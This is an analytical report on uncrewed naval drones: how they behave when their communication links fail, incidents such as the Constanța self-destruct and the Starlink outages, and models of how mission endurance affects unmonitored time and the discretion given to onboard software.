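Russia's other countermeasures mostly don't target the radio link. In 2024 helicopters and warplanes began to hunt the boats, and Thirteen admits that this disrupted missions. Ukraine responded with the gun turrets and missiles. He claims the helicopters have since stopped coming and that jets now attack from a distance and mostly miss. Russia also sends reconnaissance drones and small camera-guided ones, which he calls effective but not a critical threat. Its ageing Be-12 seaplanes help find and track the boats, and Ukraine has attacked these planes on the ground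 (The Maritime Executive's *Ukrainian Drones Hit Russian Patrol Boats and Maritime Patrol Aircraft* (2026)).

Floating barriers protect the harbours, and one stopped a Ukrainian boat at Sevastopol in 2023. Operators have since learned to find a barrier's weakest point and jump the boat over it at speed. Benghazi had no barriers, as Altman and Rogoway note, so the success there is weak evidence of how the same boats would do at a defended Russian port.

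Russia's most effective response may have been to withdraw most of the Black Sea Fleet to Novorossiysk or the Sea of Azov. Thirteen told the Associated Press in December 2025 that his campaign had probably "reached a plateau" because the enemy had adapted. With fewer ships at sea, the drones wait longer for a target, so somebody has to watch an empty screen for more hours.

### Days at sea under remote control

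Ukraine has relied largely on human attention to run its long naval drone missions, which suggests that longer missions don't automatically give software more discretion. The boats travel for many hours and sometimes hunt for days, with explosives aboard and an enemy trying to cut their links. Their operators say a pilot watches throughout. The operator called Thirteen told the BBC that he ends a job "as exhausted as a squeezed lemon".

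Ukraine can afford to keep people in control of its naval drones on short missions. At the market price, the ten boats that went after the Ivanovets cost about $2.5 million, and the ship was worth $60 million to $70 million. If each of ten boats had its own pilot for a 60-hour hunt, which is about as long as a Magura V5 can stay out, the unit would need 75 eight-hour shifts, and these would add very little to the cost. Four patrol boats that stayed out for 30 days would need 360 shifts on the same basis, and most of those would produce no result. The Ukrainian case is therefore good evidence that software doesn't need much discretion on missions of hours or a few days, but much weaker evidence about missions that last a month.

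We should also be cautious about the operators' account because it comes largely from one military unit. The SBU has published much less about how it steers its boats, and an intelligence agency might keep quiet about automation that works. "A pilot is constantly monitoring" could also mean that one tired person is watching six video feeds, and nobody has published the ratio of pilots to boats.

The boat that Thirteen expects to have one day would be a bigger change than automatic terminal guidance. If software could search by itself and decide which vessels were military, endurance would matter a great deal, because a boat on a 60-hour search might meet dozens of ships, and each would be another chance to attack the wrong one.

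## What do the vessels do when they lose contact with their operators?

Ukraine's pilots can steer their boats only while a radio link works, and Russia tries hard to break it. Links also fail because of waves, software faults or trouble at a satellite company. The boat then falls back on its programmed lost-link behaviour. A vessel can carry several links, so the seriousness of a failure depends partly on which one is lost.

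### What each link carries

| Link | What it carries | Reach | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line-of-sight radio | Video and steering commands | About 25 km to a ship's mast | The boat goes over the horizon, or an enemy jams the signal |
| Satellite broadband | Several video feeds | Most of the world, where the provider allows it | Outages, congestion, jamming, or an antenna that loses the sky in rough water |
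| Narrowband satellite messages | Position, alarms, short commands | Most or all of the world | Messages arrive late, and there is no room for video |
| Relay by another craft | Whatever the relay's radio can pass on | About 230 km with an aircraft at 3,000 metres | The relay leaves, breaks down or gets shot down |

The reach of line-of-sight radio depends mostly on the height of the antennas, because the Earth curves away beneath the signal. If *h*₁ and *h*₂ are the two heights in metres, the distance in kilometres is roughly:

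*d* = 4.1(√*h*₁ + √*h*₂)

A boat with its antenna one metre above the water can reach a 25-metre mast from about 25 kilometres away, but another boat like itself from only 8. A relay aircraft greatly extends the range while it is airborne. Even with Reapers, which can fly for about 27 hours, a navy would need at least 27 flights to cover a 30-day patrol.

Far out in an ocean, that mostly leaves satellites. Admiral Caudle told a conference in October 2026 that what uncrewed systems have done in Ukraine is much harder across 5,000 nautical miles of Pacific, according to Shephard Media's *Who commands the uncrewed systems when the mothership goes down?*

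Video needs a much faster link than status reports do. A boat might send video at two megabits per second, which is a modest rate. A status report with its position, speed, fuel level and alarms might fit into 100 bytes, or 800 bits. A narrowband link that carries 2,400 bits per second could send that report in a third of a second, but would need almost 14 minutes to send one second of the video.

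"Connected" can mean that somebody is steering the boat, or only that somebody knows where it is. Sidharth Kaushal, a researcher at a London defence think tank, says satellite antennas help operators guide sea drones and classify targets from video (RUSI's *Musk ordered shutdown of Starlink satellite service in Ukraine* (2025)). Ground Control, a company that sells satellite links, describes a backup link that carries only the vessel's health, alarms, mission status, simple commands and sometimes a compressed image.

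An operator who has only the backup link can tell a boat to stop, but can't see a fishing vessel in front of it. If a message takes a minute each way and the operator thinks for a minute, a boat at 12 knots travels 0.6 nautical miles between sending a report and receiving an order. The backup link may be good enough for a boat that measures waves in empty ocean, but it is not nearly good enough for deciding whether to fire.

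### Six possible responses

A boat has to infer from silence that it has lost contact. *Model Checking for Decision Making System of Long Endurance Unmanned Surface Vehicle* (Niu, Ji and colleagues, 2021) describes a common method for the C-Enduro, a British surveillance boat that runs on solar, wind and diesel power. The boat listens for "heartbeats", short messages that show the link is working. Designers have to choose how long the silence must last before the boat treats the link as lost. With a ten-second limit, one wave over the antenna might send a boat home, while a ten-minute limit lets a boat at 12 knots travel two more nautical miles before it reacts.

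| Response | What it costs | When it is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the engines | The mission halts and the boat drifts | In traffic, near rocks or near an enemy who could capture it |
| Hold position | The mission halts, and the boat keeps using energy | In traffic, or if the enemy knows where it is |
| Return | The mission ends, perhaps because of a two-minute fault | When the way back is crowded, or an enemy could follow the boat to its base |
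| Continue the route | Nobody can change the plan | When something has changed on the route, or the boat has also lost GPS |
| Continue the mission | People give up decisions about tasks, and perhaps about targets | When the boat is armed or its orders are out of date |
| Self-destruct | The boat, and any evidence of what went wrong | When people, ships or a port are nearby |

A boat that stops when it loses contact can still obstruct other vessels. In July 2025, a drone boat stalled off California and another drone boat hit it, though Reuters didn't report a lost link as the cause. The owner also can't count on someone else to collect a stopped boat. CHIRP, a confidential reporting scheme for safety at sea, notes that state-funded rescue services don't have to recover uncrewed vessels, and that a damaged one can be dangerous to approach. In December 2025, Romania's military blew up a Sea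 Baby drone 36 nautical miles off Constanța because it endangered shipping, according to Baird Maritime's *Romania says it destroys maritime drone in Black Sea; Ukraine denies involvement*. Ukraine's SBU said it hadn't lost any Sea Baby drones.

If the C-Enduro loses contact, has enough battery power and detects no ship that it must give way to, it holds position until the signal returns and the control station plans a new path. The published rules don't cover a boat that is out of contact when a ship is approaching, because the conditions for starting to avoid a collision include a working link. This may be a mistake in the write-up rather than in the boat itself. Niu and colleagues also assume that the boat detects traffic accurately using the position signals that ships broadcast, but many small craft don't broadcast any.

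Returning after losing contact is standard for uncrewed aircraft, which can't stop in mid-air. *Tekever AR5 Evolution Mk 2* (2023), a report by the UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch, describes a typical case. A surveillance drone lost its satellite link and turned onto a return route that its operators had set in advance. A backup satellite channel restored control about two minutes later, so the loss was almost harmless. A slow boat with the same rule and no backup could lose days of travel by turning back for a fault that fixes itself.

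The last two ways of carrying on differ a lot in discretion. A boat that continues along its route needs only navigation autonomy. A boat that continues its mission may have to decide which vessel to investigate, and if it is armed, somebody must have settled beforehand whether it may still attack. (US policy restricts what some weapons may attack after they lose contact.)

*A Red Teaming Framework for Securing AI in Maritime Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes a vessel that people in a remote operations centre normally control over Starlink. If the link drops, computer-vision software takes over and can continue the mission. Researchers tested the system in British waters and at a NATO exercise in Portugal. In the riskier tests, they used smaller boats and limited the software, for example by keeping the throttle under manual control throughout. These precautions were sensible, but they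 make those tests weak evidence of how the vessel would behave on its own.

### Four boats on a timer

The best-documented case of naval drones losing contact comes from the Black Sea. *Comunicat de presă* (Ministerul Apărării Naționale, 2026), a release from Romania's defence ministry, gives a timeline based partly on Ukraine's answers to 14 questions.

On the afternoon of 4 June 2026, Ukraine lost contact with four Sargan-3000 boats near Sevastopol, about 250 kilometres from the Romanian coast. They were heading for the eastern Black Sea. At 06:20 the next morning, Romanian officials learned of a floating object at a berth in the port of Constanța. At 09:54, Ukraine's navy warned that the four boats were about to self-destruct and gave the time window. It couldn't cancel the self-destruct command without the connection it had lost.

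The boat in the port exploded at 10:27, about 33 minutes after the warning and about 500 metres from an oil terminal. Romania had evacuated the area, and nobody was hurt. The authorities also cleared more than 1,000 people from beaches, according to Marine Link's *Maritime Drone Self-Detonates in Constanta Port* (2026). The other three boats had blown up at sea by early afternoon.

Ukraine blamed Russian electronic warfare and called the incident isolated, as Marica reported in *Ukraine confirms loss of control over four naval drones* (2026). Russia's embassy said Russia wasn't involved.

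Unless the times or distances are badly wrong, the boat's engine was running for much of the night, although Ukraine's navy said at first that it had "drifted" towards the coast. To cover 250 kilometres between the afternoon and 06:20, the boat had to average between 7 and 11 knots. A one-knot current would have carried it 35 kilometres at most.

It also went roughly west when its mission was to the east, so it wasn't continuing its route. Jamming may have disrupted its navigation too, or it may have been following an instruction to return. Neither possibility explains how it got about three nautical miles inside the harbour entrance and through a gap only 60 feet wide, which The Maritime Executive's *Mystery Surrounds Drone Explosion in Port of Constanta* (2026) calls a mystery.

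The boats' endurance made losing contact much more dangerous, because they had enough fuel to carry explosives into another country overnight. A small loitering munition that loses contact will come down within minutes, usually nearby.

A timer is crude, but it works even if a boat can no longer determine its position. Romania asked Ukraine to program its boats to self-destruct only in a safe area, away from Romanian interests. That would be better than a timer as long as the boat's navigation works, but if jamming has also given the boat a false position, it may blow up in the wrong place or not at all. A cancel command needs only a few bytes. The Constanța boat carried a Starlink terminal and an array of other antennas, so it may have had a backup link, but evidently no cancel command got through.

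### A patrol boat in a shipping lane

The right response can depend on where the boat is when the link fails. Suppose a patrol boat is crossing a shipping lane three nautical miles wide at 10 knots, and has one mile left to cross when its software concludes that it has lost contact. A container ship four miles away is heading straight for the boat at 18 knots and will arrive in just over 13 minutes.

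If the boat stops or holds position, it stays in the ship's path. A one-knot current would move a drifting boat about 400 metres in that time. That might be enough for the ship to miss it, or it might put the boat in the next ship's path. The ship's crew may not notice a small, low boat until late, and a large ship can need more than a mile to stop.

The boat will leave the lane in six minutes if it continues, or in 12 if it turns back. But if its mission is to trail a freighter up the lane, continuing the mission could keep it in traffic for hours. Self-destruction would leave wreckage in front of the container ship.

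The best rule here is probably to continue until clear of the lane, avoiding anything in the way, and then hold position at an agreed point. This requires a chart and working sensors, but the software makes no decisions about the mission. The operators also know where to look. After an hour at 10 knots, a vessel that could have gone in any direction might be anywhere in an area of 314 square nautical miles.

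The weak part of the plan is "avoid anything in the way". *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) describes a hypothetical crewless cargo ship whose remote operator sees a collision coming and loses the link just before he can act. Software takes over, but rain and salt have affected the cameras. The ship doesn't follow the collision rules, and several people on the other vessel die. This combination of failures is plausible. Rough seas and bad weather also degrade radio links, as Unmanned Systems Technology points out, so a boat may lose contact with its operators just when its cameras are at their worst.

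*Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) describes an attempt to make software better at choosing an emergency manoeuvre. One program draws a few short, straight paths that stay in the water and keep a minimum distance from hazards. A model that can interpret images then picks one, and a human operator can overrule it. The model chooses once and doesn't replan, so the method suits the short wait before a person takes over. It isn't meant for a boat that has been out of contact for an hour.

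### When one network fails for every boat

In August 2025 a global Starlink outage left two dozen uncrewed US Navy boats bobbing off California and halted a test for almost an hour. *Starlink Outage Exposes Pentagon's Growing Reliance on SpaceX* (Marine Link, 2026) bases this account on internal Navy documents and a source who spoke to Reuters. It doesn't specify whether the boats were programmed to stop or officials called a halt.

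If one boat loses contact, software can give its lane to a neighbour, but losing contact with all the boats at once is a different problem. The 24 boats lost their links together because they all relied on one company's network. If each link had failed independently 0.1 percent of the time, they would almost never have all failed at once. A group that has lost its satellite link can still coordinate by local radio if its boats are close enough and its software can divide work without a person. Nothing in the report suggests that these boats did so.

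The Navy had run into a different problem that April in California, where Starlink had trouble carrying the data needed to control several boats and flying drones during tests. The Navy concluded in a safety report that "Starlink reliance exposed limitations under multiple-vehicle load", and it also faulted Silvus radios and a Viasat network system. Connection problems disrupted another series of tests in the weeks before the August outage, for reasons that weren't immediately clear.

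The April result matters more for large groups because the data load grows with the number of boats. If each boat sends three video feeds at two megabits per second, ten boats need to upload 60 megabits per second from a small patch of sea, and 100 boats need 600. The Navy can buy more capacity, or it can use software on each boat to analyze the video and send only what looks important. Filtering the video this way greatly reduces the data sent, but it lets the software decide what its supervisors see.

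### The dispute over Crimea

A provider can also refuse to supply the link. In 2022 Ukraine wanted to attack the Russian fleet at Sevastopol with drones that used Starlink, which belongs to Elon Musk's company SpaceX. Accounts of what happened conflict.

- Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk, as quoted in The Week's *Elon Musk used Starlink, which saved Ukraine, to thwart a Ukrainian attack*, said that Musk had secretly told engineers to turn off coverage within 100 kilometres of the Crimean coast. The drones then lost their connection and washed ashore.
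- Musk replied that the area had never had coverage and that SpaceX "did not deactivate anything". He said he had refused an emergency request to activate it as far as Sevastopol, according to Fortune (2023).
- Isaacson then corrected himself. The Ukrainians had thought that coverage reached Crimea, he wrote, but it didn't, and Musk declined to extend it (Snopes (2023)).
- Witnesses told the newspaper Ukrainska Pravda that Musk had deliberately switched coverage off during the attack, according to Euromaidan Press' *UP*.

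Isaacson's correction makes his original version poor evidence. The correction fits Musk's account, but the two aren't independent, because Isaacson had originally relied on conversations with Musk. The witnesses contradict Musk, though from a boat's position a new shutdown would be hard to distinguish from an old boundary that nobody had mentioned.

If coverage has a known edge, planners can program the boat to, for instance, hold its course past that line. If a provider can withdraw coverage during a mission, the boat needs a safe response to losing contact wherever it is. Musk's explanation also means that a company director weighed the risk of escalation and effectively vetoed a military operation.

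SpaceX has since restricted its service in other ways. In 2023 it said it had acted to stop Ukraine using Starlink for drone attacks and some other purposes, but did not say how (Insurance Journal (2025)). In early 2026 it imposed a speed limit of 75 kilometres per hour (about 40 knots) on terminals to hinder Russian drones, according to the Jamestown Foundation. If the limit applied at sea, a Magura V5 could have cruised normally but lost its link during a final sprint at 42 knots.

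Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, says Russia had also built naval drones for a big campaign in 2026 but couldn't use them after SpaceX blocked its access to Starlink (Euromaidan Press' *Russia planned major naval counteroffensive against Ukraine in 2026*). Beskrestnov has an interest in saying so, but Ukraine's reliance on Starlink makes the claim plausible.

### Silence by choice

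Sometimes a commander chooses not to use a working link. Under emission control, an uncrewed vessel stops sending even video and status reports, because an enemy who measures a signal's direction from two places can locate the transmitter. Adding satellites improves the link but doesn't remove this risk.

A boat that has stopped transmitting can still receive, so operators could order it to turn back and it could obey without replying. But they couldn't see whether they needed to intervene, so that time still counts as unmonitored under this report's definition. Going silent can also make the boat worse at avoiding collisions, because it may mean turning off the radar and the device that broadcasts the boat's position to other ships. With both off, the boat depends largely on its cameras, and other crews have less warning that it is there.

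Software must distinguish planned silence from a lost link, or the boat will go home whenever its commander orders silence to keep it hidden. One solution is to set a time for the next contact. The boat follows its existing orders until then and starts its lost-link behaviour only if it fails to make contact at that time. During a 48-hour silence, it must therefore handle whatever it meets under those orders.

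A boat can make itself harder to locate by compressing its status report into a burst lasting under a second, instead of sending continuous video, or by using a narrow beam that points at the sky. It also needs to send less if its software can handle more by itself. *Autonomous Vehicles in Support of Naval Operations* (National Academies, 2005) made that argument for undersea vehicles, which can hardly use radio at all. With surface vessels, a commander can choose how much risk of detection to accept to see what the group is doing.

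### How rare are long gaps?

The argument for not worrying much about lost contact is that satellite networks have become cheap and dense. Starlink has close to 10,000 satellites, so losing a few makes little difference. Futurism notes that the company claims average uptime of more than 99.9 percent, which would leave at most 43 minutes of outage in a 30-day mission. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute told Reuters that users accept the risk of an outage "because of the benefits you get from the ubiquity" Starlink provides.

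Backup links strengthen his case. If a second link works 99 percent of the time and fails independently of the first, both will be down at the same time for about 26 seconds in 30 days. The Lightfish was watched around the clock for 71 days during its crossing, which also suggests that a navy can stay in touch with a slow boat across an ocean if it wants to.

Clark is probably right about peacetime voyages, and the August outage supports him to some extent, since even a global failure disrupted the Navy for less than an hour. But an average over millions of customers is a poor guide to how well a small boat stays connected in heavy seas, and two links on one boat may share a power supply or face the same jammer. In war, long gaps are likely to come from jamming and deliberate silence, which the company's uptime figure doesn't measure. Ukraine had access to the same dense network in June 2026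 and still lost four boats overnight.

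## Does longer endurance give the controller more discretion?

Ukraine's four lost boats were out of contact for less than a day. A vessel with fuel for a month could be on its own for much longer, and few navies will want to pay somebody to watch it for all 720 hours. A long mission therefore means the controller runs unsupervised for more time. Whether the controller also gets more discretion depends on what people allow it to do during that time.

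### Counting the unwatched hours

The model here is illustrative, and its inputs are round numbers, not measurements of real vessels. Suppose that a mission lasts *T* hours, and that for a share *c* of it a person is watching and able to intervene. The unmonitored time is:

*U* = *T*(1 − *c*)

If the controller makes *d* decisions an hour, it makes *dU* decisions without review. In the hypothetical harbour patrol at the start of this report, software made a few dozen decisions in a week about which boat went where. One decision every four hours would be 42 a week, so *d* = 0.25 is a reasonable value for a quiet patrol.

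Orders also go out of date. A ceasefire might begin, or a fishing fleet might move into the patrol area. If relevant changes arrive at random, at an average rate of *m* per hour, the chance that at least one arrives during a gap of *g* hours is:

1 − exp(−*mg*)

If one relevant change occurs every ten days, *m* is 1/240. The table applies these values to a munition that nobody watches during its last 30 minutes, an attack boat that people watch for 95 percent of a 60-hour mission, and a patrol ship that somebody reviews for ten minutes every six hours over a month.

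| | Munition | Attack boat | Patrol ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmonitored time | 30 minutes | 3 hours | 700 hours |
| Longest gap | 30 minutes | Up to 3 hours | 5 hours 50 minutes |
| Unreviewed decisions | About 0.1 | About 0.8 | 175 |
| Chance that orders go out of date in the longest gap | 0.2% | Up to 1.2% | 2.4% |

The attack boat's three unmonitored hours could be one long outage or 60 lapses of three minutes each. The patrol ship has 1,400 times as much unmonitored time as the munition, but its longest gap is only about 12 times as long as the munition's.

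If the patrol ship stayed out for 60 days instead of 30, its unmonitored time would double to 1,400 hours, and its longest gap would still be 5 hours 50 minutes. The review schedule sets the gap. Here are three ways to watch the same 30-day mission:

| Schedule | Unmonitored time | Longest gap | Chance that orders go out of date in the longest gap | Expected time on out-of-date orders, whole mission |
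|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten minutes every six hours | 700 hours | 5 hours 50 minutes | 2.4% | 8 hours |
| Ten minutes once a day | 715 hours | 23 hours 50 minutes | 9.5% | 34 hours |
| Continuous watch, except for one silent week | 168 hours | 168 hours | 50% | 47 hours |

The last column assumes that each review brings the orders up to date at once. For a short gap, the expected time on out-of-date orders is roughly *mg*²/2, so it grows with the square of the gap. Moving from a review every six hours to one a day adds only 15 hours of unmonitored time, but it quadruples the time the ship spends following orders somebody would have changed. The silent week leads to more time on out-of-date orders than daily reviews do, although it involves less than a quarter of the unmonitored time.

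Endurance still matters because there is a 95 percent chance of at least one relevant change during 700 unwatched hours. A commander should therefore expect the orders to go out of date at some point on a long mission, and the schedule mostly determines how long they stay out of date.

The results depend heavily on *m*. In a war zone with one relevant change a day, even the six-hour schedule would leave the orders out of date in 22 percent of gaps. The formula is also too optimistic because it treats changes and gaps as unrelated. An enemy may jam the radios when it attacks, so the ship would lose contact just as its orders went out of date.

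*dU* also does not measure discretion, because it counts a turn around a buoy and a shot at a ship as one decision each and leaves out whether anybody authorised the software to shoot.

### How long can a robot be left alone?

Whether six hours is a long gap depends on what the vessel can handle by itself. *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, by the computer scientists Olsen and Goodrich, offers a way to measure this. A robot's effectiveness usually declines after its user stops paying attention, and its neglect time is how long its effectiveness stays above the level the user has set as acceptable.

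Their example is a simple robot that travels in one direction until it meets a tree or a rock, then stops and waits. Its neglect time is roughly the time to the next obstacle or turning point. Making the world much bigger doesn't change the neglect time if the obstacles stay the same distance apart. Similarly, a boat with 30 days of fuel should need help as often as a boat with two days of fuel if they have the same software and the water is equally busy. Neglect time and endurance are separate properties, so a boat could easily have a neglect time of 20 minutes and an endurance of a month.

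Problems start when the longest gap exceeds the neglect time. A boat with a neglect time of 20 minutes and a gap of 5 hours 50 minutes could do its job badly for five and a half hours. The problem may not be obvious from its instruments. Olsen and Goodrich point out that a robot can approach its target quickly while heading into a dead end. Similarly, a patrol boat might follow the wrong freighter all night while keeping station perfectly.

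Slowing a robot down also lengthens its neglect time, because it takes longer to reach the next obstacle. This is a poor solution if the robot needs to arrive quickly, but it may be fine if its job is to study the rocks and trees on the way, which is closer to what a patrol boat does. Slowing down helps less when the obstacle is moving towards the ship. A ship that slows from 12 knots to 4 takes three times as long to reach a reef, but only a third longer to meet a ferry coming straight at it at 20 knots.

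Neglect time also limits how many vessels one person can look after, a number that Olsen and Goodrich call fan-out. If *IE* is the effort of each interaction, measured here in minutes, and *NT* is the neglect time, then:

fan-out = (*IE* + *NT*) / *IE*

If the patrol ship can manage alone for the 350 minutes between reviews and needs ten minutes of attention at each one, the fan-out is 36, more than the 30 medium USVs in the Navy's 2026 order. Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* bases a similar equation on "activity time", or how long a robot can act effectively before it needs another command. A vessel carrying explosives, for instance, may have a long activity time and still be one that nobody wants to neglect.

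In practice, fan-out has ranged from less than one, when two or three people run a single robot, to about 12 to 16 robots for one person. It is limited partly because interaction effort rises with the number of robots, as the user has to find the robot that needs help and then work out what has happened to it. Olsen and Goodrich suspect that this catching up is the main limit on fan-out, however capable the robots become.

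The rate of decisions matters a lot for a ten-minute review. At one decision every four hours, the reviewer has one or two to check after each gap, which is easy. At ten an hour, in a crowded strait, the reviewer has 58 to check, with about ten seconds for each. The reviewer could look at all of them and still approve a mistake that a longer look would have caught.

Olsen and Goodrich found that people who had less trust in a robot's intelligence left it alone for less time. A team that has watched a boat through three uneventful weeks may therefore be willing to leave it alone for longer in the fourth, even though its software hasn't changed. Longer endurance could plausibly loosen supervision in this way without anyone deciding that it should.

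### When waiting helps a group

An operator may get better results from a swarm by waiting between commands so that the robots have time to settle, an idea called "neglect benevolence."

In *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction* (2012), Walker, Nunnally and colleagues tested this with 21 people, each of whom steered 40 simulated robots around a 100-by-100-metre area to find coloured targets. A target counted only if at least six robots detected it at once, so it helped to keep the swarm together. Each robot misread a new heading by a random amount, then averaged its heading with its neighbours' until they agreed. Every participant did the task with no communication delay, with a ten-second delay in each direction, and with that same delay plus a display that predicted the robots' positions.

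| Condition | Commands, on average | Connectivity of the swarm | Targets found, out of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 27.8 | 0.084 | 19.9 |
| Delay | 17.8 | 0.111 | 16.7 |
| Delay with prediction | 18.9 | 0.116 | 18.9 |

People who had to wait gave fewer commands, and their swarms held together better. But they found 16 percent fewer targets unless they had the predictive display, so the forced wait did more harm than good.

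The theoretical evidence is stronger than this experiment. *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms* (Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues, 2014) proves that neglect benevolence exists for a class of linear systems and gives an algorithm for finding the best time to intervene. *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction with Robotic Swarms* (Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues, 2015) reports that people can learn to approximate the best timing and that suitable displays help them.

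An officer commanding a group of naval boats probably benefits from waiting only a few minutes between orders. Most of the formation changes that Vander Hook and colleagues plotted took less than five minutes, so an officer who ordered a new formation every two minutes would often interrupt a change before it finished. Once the boats are in formation, the officer no longer has this reason to wait.

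The predictive display doesn't suit long gaps either. It used each robot's heading and speed to project its position 20 seconds ahead, which is 10 metres at half a metre per second. A ship at 10 knots covers about 58 nautical miles in 5 hours 50 minutes. If its software is allowed to choose which vessels to investigate, a straight line from its last known position will be a poor guide to where it is.

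### Why a longer mission might bring more discretion

One argument is that nobody can write orders for everything that may happen in a month. Ten circumstances that could each turn out either way produce 1,024 combinations, too many for a commander to cover. Olsen and Goodrich describe a similar problem with a robot that takes its instructions in formal logic. It might work alone for a long time, but writing the instructions could easily take more attention than the robot saves. A busy commander is more likely to state a purpose ("find out what is using this channel") and leave the controller to work out how to achieve it.

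This argument is stronger for long gaps in contact than for long endurance, because a commander who can send new orders every six hours only has to write orders that will last six hours. Ukraine's operators, for example, could redirect boats in the middle of a mission. A commander may need less foresight for a 60-day patrol with frequent contact than for a three-day patrol with none.

Labor cost is a second reason to expect more discretion. Watching the patrol ship continuously for 720 hours takes 720 hours of work, whereas checking it for ten minutes every six hours takes 20. A navy could save at most half an hour by not watching the munition. Longer endurance therefore creates a strong incentive to give up continuous monitoring, and the incentive grows with the number of vessels.

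In principle, a navy could stop watching and keep the rules just as narrow. The vessel would stop whenever it reached a decision that it wasn't allowed to make, and wait for the next review. The trouble is how much waiting this involves. Suppose again that one such decision comes up every four hours on average, and that nobody answers between reviews. The average time the ship works before it has to stop is:

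(1 − exp(−*dg*)) / *d*

With *d* = 0.25 and *g* = 5.83, that is just over three hours, so the ship would spend nearly half of every gap waiting. With one review a day, it would spend 83 percent of the gap waiting. The munition would lose only about 6 percent of its half hour.

A commander who sees a $40 million ship standing still for half the month will be tempted to let its software make those decisions. This seems the most likely way for longer endurance to increase the controller's discretion, although the effect depends on the review schedule, and no navy has published figures that would test it. The evidence on whether navies will stop watching is mixed. The US Navy kept a constant watch on Lightfish, but that was one experimental boat, so it is weak evidence of what the Navy will do with hundreds.

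The argument from radio silence depends less on a commander's convenience. Under emission control, nobody can view the vessel's sensor data or answer its queries, even if the navy has plenty of staff. Endurance limits how long this silence can last, because a boat with two days of fuel can't operate silently for a week.

The commander can still broadcast news, such as a ceasefire, to a silent boat, so a week of silence needn't mean a 50 percent chance of out-of-date orders. Broadcasting greatly reduces the risk from changes the commander knows about, but it doesn't help with those only the boat has detected, such as a fishing fleet that has drifted into its path. In those cases, a controller under long silence must either act without approval or do nothing, and its orders have to specify in advance which to do.

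### Captains whom London couldn't watch

Navies have had controllers out of reach before. In the age of sail, the Admiralty in London could neither observe a captain abroad nor quickly send him new orders. If a relevant change occurred every ten days, as in the model, a captain who went six months without new orders would have had to deal with about 18 changes.

The economist Allen (2002), in *The British Navy Rules*, argues that the Royal Navy dealt with this through incentives. The British systematically beat their opponents, especially the French, and Allen finds that better ships and training can't explain it. He hypothesizes that the navy's rules gave its officers stronger reasons to fight.

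*The Institutional Revolution* (Koyama, 2012), a review of Allen's later book of the same name, describes how the rules worked. The Articles of War, the navy's disciplinary code, required British ships always to engage enemy vessels and allowed no excuse for inaction. Officers could earn large sums in prize money from the ships they captured. Their subordinates also monitored them, which was useful when the Admiralty was thousands of miles away.

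Under this arrangement, captains went a long time without review, and the Admiralty had to leave many details to them because nobody in London could know the local situation. But the Admiralty didn't let them choose whether to fight, the choice it most feared they would misuse. So a long absence can coexist with very little discretion over one important decision.

Koyama notes that the rule's rigidity was inefficient compared with an ideal arrangement, since a captain sometimes has good reason to avoid a battle. The Admiralty would have wanted exceptions if it could have seen everything, but it couldn't check whether an excuse was genuine, so it accepted some bad battles to prevent captains from inventing reasons to stay away.

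In *Rum, Sodomy and the Nash*, a response on the academic blog Crooked Timber, Farrell (2005) objects to Allen's treatment of the rules as an efficient solution to a monitoring problem. A general weakness of such explanations is that a rule can turn out to be useful even if nobody adopted it for that reason. Koyama admires Allen's book but also regards its arguments as intriguing hypotheses rather than definitive explanations. The comparison with uncrewed vessels, however, requires only that a navy held captains it couldn't observe to a strict rule about fighting. That could be true even if the rule did little to help Britain win.

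The rest of the comparison is weaker. Prize money and the threat of punishment work on people who want wealth and fear disgrace, so they would not affect software. An uncrewed vessel also has no lieutenant aboard who can tell the Admiralty afterwards what the captain did, although it can keep a detailed log. The modern rule would usually have the opposite aim, since the Admiralty wanted to stop its captains from avoiding a fight and a navy today is more likely to worry that a vessel will start one.

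Koyama describes a broader pattern in Allen's book, in which institutions of this kind gave way as it became easier to measure what people did. Faster communication would probably have a similar effect, because a headquarters that can ask what is happening has less need to rely on a blunt rule. During the Crimean War, a telegraph cable across the Black Sea put British and French commanders in direct contact with London and Paris. Navies gained less, because cables reached only as far as ports, and a ship at sea remained out of contact until it called at one.

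A commander on the spot could also cut the cable. The American admiral George Dewey cut the one to Hong Kong after his victory in Manila Bay in 1898, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Introductory Essay*. A small government ship, the McCulloch, then carried his messages for Washington to Hong Kong. The crossing is roughly 630 nautical miles, so it would have taken just over two days each way at 12 knots. Whatever his reasons, Dewey replaced a link that worked in hours or less with one that took most of a week for a question and an answer.

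Ships eventually carried wireless. The Strategist's *War at sea 1914-15* (2015), from an Australian defence policy institute, describes how the British Admiralty tried to coordinate widely separated forces by radio before the First World War. Its peacetime exercises gave little warning of how hard this would be, because most were set pieces in which ships could see each other. The problems appeared only in the Grand Manoeuvres, which were too rare and too short to reveal them fully.

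These episodes are weak evidence about how much discretion officers lost, because a headquarters that can give more orders may still choose not to. They do show that a new link can work less well than the people planning around it expect. Short exercises may not reveal this problem, and the same is true of the public tests of boats that divide work among themselves.

### Why it might not

The first argument against a link between endurance and discretion is that ships are slow, so there is usually time to ask a human. If a patrol ship travelling at 10 knots detects an unknown vessel 12 nautical miles away, heading straight for it at 15 knots, they will meet in 29 minutes. That is enough time for a call, an explanation and a second look. By contrast, a munition flying at 100 knots would reach a vehicle it detected two kilometres ahead in 39 seconds.

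The 29 minutes help only if an operator answers. If the patrol ship has to wait for its next scheduled review, the chance that the review will start in time is about 8 percent. So the argument is strong for a ship that can wake an operator whenever it needs to, but weak for one operating in silence. It also depends on what is approaching, because a low attack boat that appears on radar at five kilometres, travelling at 40 knots, leaves the patrol ship about three minutes.

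People can also recall a ship. If an officer notices on the twelfth day that the patrol is in the wrong place, she can order it to stop or turn round, and much of the mistake can be undone. This is an advantage over a munition, which may have hit something before anybody notices the error. But somebody still has to notice the error before recalling the ship. On the six-hour schedule, a ship might follow the wrong vessel for almost six hours before an officer can call it off, and the episode at Constanța suggests that a cancel order may not get through even when people know something is wrong.

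Most decisions on a long voyage concern navigation. The proportion would be even higher on an ocean crossing than in the harbour patrol, because there is little else to do. If we only counted decisions, a month at sea would seem to give the controller a great deal of freedom, though nearly all of those decisions would be small changes in heading.

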